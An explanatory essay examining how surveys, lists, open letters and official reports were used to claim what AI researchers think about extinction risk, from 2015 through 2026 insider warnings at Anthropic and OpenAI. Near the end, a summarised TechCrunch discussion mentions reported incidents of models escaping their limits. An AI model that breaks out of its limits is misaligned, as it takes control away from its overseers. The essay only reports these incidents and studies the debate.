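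Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he judged that his own forecasts had underestimated progress too. Even if experts underestimated progress on mathematics and software for a few years, that does not show that their date for AGI is too late, because their remaining doubts may be about other abilities, for which nobody has a track record yet.

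In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier after a new METR report on AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, alongside many sceptics. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think it could arrive as soon as 2027. Journalists and bloggers chose which people to quote, so these views are weak evidence of what most researchers expect. If these forecasts are right, though, only the six of the 80 Fellows who answered "10–25 years" chose the correct answer.

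## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction

By 2023, people who wanted to warn the public about AI were claiming that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. They were reading too much into a survey, as a sceptic had in 2016.

The number comes from a survey AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022 among researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. On 4 August, Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence. She also asked some of them one of two new questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

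Grace described these as questions "about human extinction explicitly" and put the words about disempowerment in the footnotes. AI Impacts' results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), lists the full questions under the headings "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI". The people who ran the survey had therefore already begun to leave disempowerment out when they described the questions briefly.

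### How the claim spread

Tristan Harris did the most to make the claim famous. He and Aza Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology and were behind *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the two gave a talk in which Harris said that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". He repeated the number, then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing with everyone on board.

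A few minutes later Raskin described an AI that improves itself and kills everyone, and said this was a real concern but "not what we're here to talk about". Although they had opened with a number about extinction, they had come to talk about nearer dangers, such as surveillance and a race between companies to release products.

The talk came out as a podcast on 24 March 2023. The episode's page, *The AI Dilemma* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023), lists the claim first among its "major takeaways". On the same day, Harris and Raskin published an essay in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) opens with the plane analogy and attributes the estimate to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies".

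A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) used an asteroid instead of a plane as his comparison. He stated the claim twice, linking to the AI Impacts results both times. He also complained that most AI researchers hardly mention superintelligence. Both could be true if many researchers worry in private, but the people who answered the survey may also not have been typical.

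BroBible's headline, "Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct", left out the 10 percent. Without that threshold, "half" is probably too low, since three-quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least some chance.

### Which question the claim came from

Three results in the 2022 survey could have been the source.

| What the question was about | Answers | Gave at least a 10% chance |
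|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming that HLMI exists | 559 | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 | Fewer than half |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 162 | 50% |

(The second row follows from the median, which was 5 percent.)

Harris mentioned our inability to control AI, which suggests he was using the last row. Tegmark didn't mention control, so he may have rounded up the 48 percent instead. Harari and his co-authors wrongly combined two rows. The "half" fits the question that 162 people answered, but "over 700" is the number who took any part of the survey.

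They also overstated the respondents' standing. AI Impacts invited everyone with a 2021 paper at either conference whose email address it could find, except for some authors randomly set aside for another team's survey. A doctoral student with one paper could take part, and respondents didn't have to work for a leading AI company.

Harris and Tegmark wrote of AI researchers, but Harari and colleagues more carefully wrote "half of those surveyed" and included the words about disempowerment in brackets. Their comparison to a plane crash was less precise, because a crash kills everyone on board, while people who have lost control of their future may still be alive.

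### The complaint about 162 answers

Two fact-checks of the claim appeared that spring. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who ignored a later survey invitation), was not convinced by it. Mathias Sundin, who writes for the site Warp News and calls himself "The Angry Optimist", was harsher. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (May 2023), he called the claim a factoid, meaning a falsehood that people come to believe because they hear it so often.

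Sundin's main argument was that few of the people surveyed had answered the question that Harris cited. AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people and 738 replied, but only 162 answered that question, and 81 of those gave extinction a chance of at least 10 percent. Sundin divided 162 by 4,271 to get a "response rate" of 4 percent, and pointed out that even among the 738, only 22 percent had answered the question.

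The figure of 81 is correct, but the 4 percent is misleading because it counts people who never saw the question as if they had declined to answer it. AI Impacts had far more questions than anyone would be willing to answer, so it showed each respondent a random selection, and nobody got both versions of the extinction question. The response rate for each version should include only the people who were asked it.

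Respondents saw a randomly chosen version, so the 162 should resemble the others, apart from those who quit before reaching the question. A small random group makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, the usual margin of error around 50 percent is about 8 points either way. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a larger sample the same question, and 51 percent of the 661 who answered gave at least 10 percent, so the "half" was not a result of the small number of answers in the earlier survey.

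Grace answered the complaint in her October 2025 FAQ, where AI Impacts reports that 97 percent of respondents answered the question about extremely bad outcomes and 95 percent answered some version of the extinction question. Those figures are from the 2023 survey, but the dispute was about the 2022 survey. In 2022, AI Impacts asked only a subset of respondents the extinction questions, and 311 of the 738 respondents answered one or the other. Grace is right about why most of the answers were missing, but "nearly everyone answered" is not true of the extinction questions in 2022.

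The question about extremely bad outcomes is the safer one to use for that year, because it went to every respondent and 559 people answered it. About 268 of them, or 48 percent, gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If all 179 respondents who left it blank would have answered less than 10 percent, the share would fall to 36 percent of all respondents.

### What is left of the other criticisms

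The relevant response rate is 17 percent, the share of invited researchers who replied at all, and the phrase "half of AI researchers" omits it. AI Impacts later found little evidence that worried people had been more likely to reply, but most of its checks, including the comparison with people who had not answered, date from 2023.

Grace sent invitations to the 2022 survey under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its alarm about AI. If the survey had mainly attracted people who share that alarm, the institute's logo should have brought in more replies. Grace saw no systematic difference, though she warns that this "was not a careful scientific experiment", because she was also changing other parts of the email. It is fair to conclude that nobody has shown the 2022 respondents to be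 unusual, but "respondents" is still a more accurate term for them than "AI researchers".

Sundin also objected that Harris had picked the more alarming of the two extinction questions, the one with a median of 10 percent instead of 5. He was right to point this out, but it made less difference to the claim than he implied, because the share was still 48 percent on the broadest question.

On average, respondents gave an extremely good outcome a 24 percent chance and an extremely bad one 14 percent. By Sundin's count, 110 people gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 percent chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad one those odds. He wrote that one could just as well announce that AI researchers see a "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" "Paradise" overstates the result, since he presumably reached 50 percent by adding the 26 percent for outcomes that were merely good. Like Dafoe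 and Russell's joke about inevitability, his example shows how easily the same data can produce opposite headlines. But it doesn't contradict Harris, since someone who expects a good outcome can still give extinction a 10 percent chance.

Sundin's last objection was to the plane analogy. Engineers can inspect a plane, he argued, but in 2023 nobody had built a superintelligence or had a blueprint for one, so asking AI researchers about the danger was like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. This is a good reason to doubt the accuracy of the researchers' estimates, but it doesn't affect whether half of them gave those estimates, which was the claim he had set out to check.

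### What "extinction" covers

The strongest criticism is that the survey question combined extinction with disempowerment. Sundin's article quotes the full question but hardly makes this criticism, focusing instead on the number of answers. Grace herself lists the problem in the FAQ among the survey's most serious weaknesses. She writes that "it isn't clear how much probability participants place on literal extinction", and that summarising the results as a risk of extinction can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind.

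She has some evidence that they did. Several respondents commented on risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things. The two halves of the question may also make people think of different causes. A respondent asked about extinction might picture an engineered virus. If asked about permanent disempowerment, the same person might picture machines making every important decision while people live on in comfort, and find that much more likely.

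Grace and colleagues noticed that respondents gave similar answers whether they were asked about "extremely bad" outcomes or specifically about extinction and disempowerment. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were at least as severe as extinction or disempowerment. This partly answers the objection that respondents were thinking of mass unemployment. The comparison can't separate estimates for extinction from those for disempowerment, because none of the survey's questions asked about extinction alone.

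A version of Harris's sentence that the 2022 data support would say that, in a survey of machine-learning researchers, half of those asked gave at least a 10 percent chance that people would lose control of AI and that this would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This version is not much less alarming than the original.

Quoting individuals also avoids the sampling problem, but it can't show what half the field believes. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. It also gave Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

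### A third who fear a nuclear-level catastrophe

A second survey from 2022 was reported in much the same way. It asked researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers can process language, whether they agreed with a list of statements. One was that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly lead, within this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent agreed. Press reports said that a third of researchers feared a nuclear-level catastrophe, and BroBible's article attributed the view to 36 percent of "artificial intelligence scientists" rather than of language researchers.

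Someone can find an event plausible without fearing or expecting it. A researcher who put the chance at 2 percent might agree with the statement or not, depending on how they understood "plausible". Many seem to have taken it to mean a fairly high chance. In the AI Impacts survey the same year, three-quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome more than a zero chance, about twice the share who agreed with the statement here. But the surveys covered different people, and the AI Impacts question had no time limit, so the gap is limited evidence.

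The statement also doesn't require superintelligence, or even a machine that resists control. A faulty early-warning system that set off a nuclear war would qualify. The statement doesn't mention extinction either, and a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war might leave billions of people alive. The survey was answered by 327 people, about 5 percent of its target population of 6,323. Sundin's complaint about Harris would have been fairer about this sample.

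### Russian roulette

AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024. On average, respondents gave a 16 percent chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment. The AI Daily Brief (2024), a newsletter, quoted a social-media user who wrote that the "average AI researcher" saw a 16 percent chance of extinction, and called these "literal Russian Roulette odds". A revolver with one bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death.

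The median answer to that question was 5 percent. The mean can be 16 percent even if nobody gives an answer near it. For example, if seven people in ten say 5 percent and the other three say 42 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is about 16.

A reader who doesn't know which researchers to believe might reasonably give each of them equal weight and adopt their mean as an estimate. But the resulting 16 percent would be the reader's own conclusion rather than the opinion of the average researcher.

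The figure also depended on which question was used. When the 2023 survey asked about extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, the mean was 9 percent. Grace and colleagues were more careful in their abstract, where they gave no mean for any of these questions and reported that most respondents thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones. Most of the press used the median. According to Scientific American, the January headlines all reported some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The median was a better number, but these headlines still equated an extremely bad outcome with extinction. The newsletter itself wrote that 58 percent of researchers gave extinction approximately a 5 percent chance, when they had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

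### Compared with the 2016 headline

Etzioni's basic error was to ask researchers when superintelligence would arrive and report their answers as a view about whether it is a threat. Harris and Tegmark did not go that far, since the survey they cited had asked about the probability of a catastrophe, but they exaggerated the catastrophe it described. The press reports on the language researchers come closest to Etzioni's mistake, because they also turned answers about what is plausible into a statement about how worried people are.

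The 2023 warnings relied on a worse sample than the 2016 claims did. "The experts" in 2016 were the 80 of 193 Fellows who replied, while "AI researchers" in 2023 were at most 738 of 4,271 authors. Both sides treated the people who replied as representative of those who didn't.

Each side also summarized the answers using a cutoff that suited its argument, 25 years for Etzioni and 10 percent for Harris. Harris stated his cutoff, so anyone in his audience who thought 10 percent was small could dismiss the claim. Readers could not tell from Etzioni's headline that "not a threat" meant "not before 2041".

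Etzioni also asked only one question, while AI Impacts asked about the same thing in several ways, which let people quote the highest result. Harris used the question with a median of 10 percent rather than the one with a median of 5, and the post about Russian roulette gave a mean of 16 percent where the median was 5. Asking in several ways is still good practice because it shows how wording affects the answers.

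The largest difference between the two errors is that Harris exaggerated a real finding, while Etzioni's survey contained no finding about danger. A corrected version of Harris's sentence would still say that a large share of respondents gave a substantial probability to a disaster for humanity, but a version of Etzioni's headline limited to what the Fellows answered would be only about dates.

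## Rival lists, open letters and official reports as evidence of consensus

Most people who claimed to speak for AI experts had no survey to cite. Some listed eminent researchers who agreed with them, some collected signatures, and some quoted a professional society or a government. With even a poor survey, readers can work out how many people did not answer, but they cannot do this with a list of names. They can do it for Etzioni's and Grace's surveys because both knew how many people they had written to.

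### Two lists from May 2015

In May 2015 Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers but was not one, tried to report the field's opinion in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* He pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted four AI researchers: Etzioni, Michael Littman of Brown University, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng.

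None of the four quotations is about Bostrom's argument, and a reader could agree with all of them and still fear a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. Littman dismissed "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". Ng said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to consciousness. Etzioni argued that intelligence does not bring a will of its own, and LeCun mostly remarked that the people who asked him about runaway AI tended not to be AI researchers.

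Scott Alexander replied on 22 May with a counter-list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex. He complained that articles like Naam's kept quoting the same few sceptics, and he named ten living researchers who disagreed with them, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He limited the list to full professors at good universities with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. David McAllester, a machine-learning professor in Chicago, spoke of an "incredibly dangerous scenario", and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, warned that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries.

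Alexander's criteria were looser about beliefs. Researchers qualified if they had repeatedly either predicted a singularity soon or warned of extreme risk. Hans Moravec is on the list because he expected machines to surpass people by 2050, but he welcomed the prospect and regarded robots as humanity's heirs. Counting him as worried treats a prediction that superintelligence will arrive soon as a belief that it is dangerous. Etzioni made the opposite mistake the following year, when he treated predictions of a distant arrival as evidence that experts did not consider it a threat.

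Two days later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, shared the list with its readers. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) called it a "comprehensive review of the opinions of prominent AI researchers". It could not have been comprehensive, because Alexander had looked only for researchers on one side.

A list of ten names is compatible with almost any balance of opinion in a field. If a field had 10,000 members and 99 percent of them were unworried, the other 100 could still fill Alexander's list ten times over. His list does refute the claim people had been making that no real expert was concerned. But neither his list nor Naam's four quotations could show how common concern was.

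One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as people who hope for life on Mars may become astrophysicists. Alexander answered that critics could not dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader replied that both groups might well be untrustworthy.

### How far apart the two camps were

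Alexander worried that rival lists would suggest a bitter controversy, which was not his impression. The sceptics he read kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points, and thought the leaders of the movement concerned about AI risk did too.

Alexander also found prominent sceptics who wanted precautions. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people needed to think about it and design safeguards. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work on even a small chance of disaster. Alexander concluded that the camps disagreed "about when we should start preparing", not about when human-level AI would arrive. That disagreement seemed to depend on whether people could deal with problems as they came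 up, or whether AI might improve so quickly that they would need to finish the work beforehand.

This is a good description of the dispute between Etzioni and his critics, written more than a year before it began. But the two camps agreed partly because they were asking for so little. Both, as Alexander described them, wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary work, and LeCun had added that there was plenty of time. The agreement about bans did not last. By 2025 some of the best-known people on the worried side were calling for a ban on superintelligence, though not on AI research as a whole.

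### The official voices of autumn 2016

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a project to assess the field every few years for a century. Its first panel had 17 members, including Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, and published its report on 1 September 2016, nineteen days before Etzioni's article. The panel's task was to describe how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The report's *Overview* went well beyond that task, stating that the "race of superhuman robots" familiar from films was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

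Few researchers would have disputed the first half of that sentence, at least as a forecast for 2030. The second half was more open to dispute, since three-quarters of the Fellows who answered Etzioni's survey that March expected superintelligence eventually.

Russell later objected that the panel had offered no argument or evidence. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Russell suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against attack, though he found it odd to defend AI by predicting that it would fail.

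He was right about the missing argument, but his paraphrase is stronger than the original. The panel had written "probably", and it was describing a race of robots like those in films, which is not quite the same as superhuman AI.

The project's organisers later presented the report as the consensus of active AI researchers. However, the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. A committee can agree more easily when it sets the extremes aside, but its agreement does not show how many researchers hold the views it left out. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* quoted a finding of no "imminent threat to humanity". A study of the next fifteen years could not support a much broader claim.

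The White House published its own report on 12 October, after asking the public for comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints long passages from both. Two scientific societies told the government what experts believed. The AAAI, which had sent out Etzioni's survey, wrote that most AI researchers "are skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" as Bostrom had described it. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that most experts considered such ideas "decades away and might never be realized". Neither gives a figure in the passages MIRI quotes.

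The AAAI's statement is hard to reconcile with its own Fellows' answers unless "prospects" means near-term prospects. The AAAI also called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering and discussed losing control of autonomous systems as a practical problem, so campaigners on either side could have quoted its submission.

The same is true of the White House report. Officials wrote that, by the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community", general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". They also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The survey was almost certainly Müller and Bostrom's, in which the median respondent also gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022. That was only six years after the report, so the officials' statement of the consensus ruled out something the median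 respondent considered possible.

The officials' best-known conclusion was that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted that sentence without the reason for it. Officials had argued that the government should address existing security, privacy and safety risks and invest in research on longer-term capabilities, and that these near-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. If so, the government did not need to know what most experts believed about superintelligence. MIRI, whose staff were among the people most worried about superintelligence, called the report "very promising".

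President Obama told Wired at about the same time that he thought it prudent to watch for signs that general intelligence was approaching, and that he expected later generations to "see it coming and figure it out". Etzioni made the same argument in 2020, calling the warning signs "canaries".

### Outsiders and deniers

Both sides stood to gain from claiming that the experts agreed with them. When Alexander became interested in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, people told him that no real expert did. If the whole field is unworried, people can dismiss anyone who worries as an outsider who doesn't understand the technology, without answering the argument.

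AI researchers who remembered earlier funding cuts also had a financial reason to play down superintelligence, even if they thought it possible. Governments had cut funding when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, as Britain did after a critical report in 1973. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades".

In the 2018 *October Newsletter*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, announced two papers on the politics of this scepticism. One was about scepticism as a political tool and used the tobacco industry as its model, because the industry had promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Baum distinguished sceptics who want to understand a question better from those who express doubt for another purpose, such as protecting profits.

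Baum found little of the second kind in the debate over superintelligence. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and most of them argued politely. He treated Etzioni's article, which compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, as an exception, and noted that Etzioni had apologised for the comparison. But he saw hints of the second kind among academics who wanted to protect their field's reputation and among technology executives who might want to avoid regulation. He warned that there could be much more of it once companies had large profits to defend.

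He also foresaw that a company might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. In 2026, critics accused AI companies of something similar.

The other side's version of the outsider charge is to call sceptics deniers. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", a definition he took from the literature on climate change. His evidence of a consensus was mostly a set of open letters with thousands of signatures.

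Yampolskiy writes that the consensus exists in "the AI Safety community, and beyond it". People who devote their careers to AI safety naturally agree that it matters. He also writes that most mainstream AI researchers had been sceptical, which was why the study of AI safety began outside universities. He responds that "the facts are not subject to a vote", citing cases such as continental drift, where most scientists were wrong. That argument is fair, but it equally weakens his own open letters as evidence.

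Calling someone a "denier" implies that the question is settled. The word suits someone who rejects measurements of a warming planet, but nobody has measured what a superintelligence would do, and a person who doubts that it would be dangerous may just find the argument weak. Yampolskiy partly accepts this. He would keep "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems, and thinks "scepticism" is fairer for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is not as strong. Russell was less careful in 2019, when he described a long series of his colleagues' objections as forms of denial.

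Accusations about motive have a similar weakness, because a researcher who wants to protect the field's funding may still be right that superintelligence is far away. Baum took no position on who was right and acknowledged that the sceptics might be. Yampolskiy disclosed that he would benefit professionally if AI safety flourished. He also declared a conflict of interest as a human who would prefer not to die.

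### Signatures

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month.

The sentence contains no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. The signatories put AI and nuclear war on the same list of priorities without saying they were equally dangerous. But within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war".

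Fisher and Severini criticise Guterres for presenting the statement as the uniform view of experts. They point out that experts disagreed about whether advanced AI would be good or bad for humanity, and about whether it would transform society at all. Even the signatories' reasons may have had little to do with technical knowledge. Hinton, the most eminent of them, has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists is largely one of temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

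Signatures are good evidence that particular people were willing to support a statement publicly. They show that Hinton and Bengio were worried, which made it absurd after May 2023 to claim that no leading researcher was. They cannot show what share of researchers agree, because someone who did not sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, feared an employer's reaction or never heard of the statement. The same limit applies to the statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, although it would at least be possible to count the colleagues who did not sign.

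In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time in support of a specific demand, so a signature is better evidence of what the signatory wants. It is weaker evidence of expert opinion, because the organisers wanted as many kinds of people as possible to sign. On the institute's website, a banner above older articles such as Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015) advertises "a stunningly broad coalition" that includes faith leaders and actors. Their support may matter a great deal in politics, but it does not show what people who build AI think.

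The signatories wanted the ban to stay until there was strong public support for superintelligence and a broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely. They did not specify how to establish that consensus. A list of signatures would be weak evidence of it, because each side could quickly produce one.

### The people building it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. According to Axios, the resignation post drew more than 110 million views.

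Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he did not quite confirm what Coxon had written. He estimated a chance of more than 10 percent over the next ten years, while Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, about three years away. "Could" can also mean anything from a remote possibility to a likely event.

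Others soon supported the warning. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

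In its headline, Zeteo promised nine experts who warned that AI "could kill us all very soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, and that humanity would be lucky to avoid the many ways AI could go badly. He was clearly alarmed, but the headline does not describe what he wrote.

These people know more about opinion inside the leading companies than any outsider does, and their posts deserve more weight than Naam's four quotations. But they use phrases such as "the people building AI", "many researchers" and "my peers" instead of giving numbers. Hubinger, Turner and Christiano worked on safety, which probably attracts the most worried people. Coxon's account is harder to dismiss on those grounds because he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Still, people tend to discuss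 their fears with colleagues who share them.

Russell had also written in 2015 that senior people who had never shown concern in public were taking the issue very seriously in private. Such reports may be true, but nobody else can check them. An anonymous survey of all researchers at the leading companies would be a much better test.

Existing surveys suggest that Hubinger is not typical of the field. In 2023 the median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years at 5 percent. Hubinger put the chance of extinction alone within ten years at more than 10 percent. AI advanced enormously between the survey and his estimate, so researchers as a whole may have moved closer to his view.

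### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was a few weeks from selling shares to the public, in an offering that Axios reported could value the company at $2 trillion, so many people took the warnings for advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio made a similar case in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). The science writer Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

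Investors did not seem to mind the possibility of an apocalypse, which Peck (2026) called "surprisingly bullish" in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*.

The investor Marc Andreessen had already made a version of this charge after the 2023 statement, when he accused some of those who warned about AI of wanting regulations that would shut out their competitors. Alexander (2026) answered all the versions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published that October. He argued that experts with no ties to the big companies were just as concerned, that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

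Alexander cited AI Impacts' 2024 survey for his first argument. Its results have been published, apparently in September 2026. The survey covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

The survey is good evidence that concern is not confined to people with a financial stake. It does not show that the two groups are equally concerned, because it did not compare them. The 2023 survey did, and researchers in companies and universities gave the same median. The "more than half" figure needs the same caution as the 2023 slogan, because Alexander does not say which version of the question produced it.

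His second argument is stronger. Shane Legg wrote in his doctoral dissertation, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and he called for careful preparation. Dario Amodei wrote a well-known paper on AI safety with Christiano and others in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. They did not invent their fears to help their companies, though they may have found since then that the fears were good for business.

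凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises in Chinese a discussion between Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, and her colleagues Sean O'Kane and Anthony Ha. Korosec thought that many researchers and executives were probably worried, but that every account of a model escaping its limits also advertises how capable the model is. O'Kane replied that the recent incidents suggested the companies did not fully understand their own systems, and did not look like polished publicity. Ha doubted that anyone could verify a figure like Hubinger's, but noted that Coxon had at least given up his job over his opinion.

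Baum had worried that companies would downplay the danger for profit, while Seymour believes they exaggerate it for the same reason. If a company's interests can explain either message, they are a poor guide to which is true.

### Telling the public what experts think

People on both sides assumed that expert opinion would sway the public. Yampolskiy cites some evidence for this, including an August 2016 study by Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and a colleague on how to communicate AI risk. According to his summary of the study's advice, it helps to mention credible people such as Hawking, Russell and Gates, and to compare AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear energy. Dafoe and Russell did both three months later in their reply to Etzioni, which cited Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky and used a nuclear reactor as a comparison.

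Telling people that Stephen Hawking was worried about superintelligence does not tell them what share of AI researchers were. Baum recommended building a consensus on superintelligence and then publicising it, because research on subjects such as climate change has found that people who believe scientists agree are more likely to accept the science.

Climate campaigners can truthfully say that nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. AI researchers have no similar consensus about AI, so a campaigner could truthfully say either that most of those surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, or that more than a third gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. An experiment could measure how much the choice of statement affects people's views by giving each statement to a different group and both to a third group.
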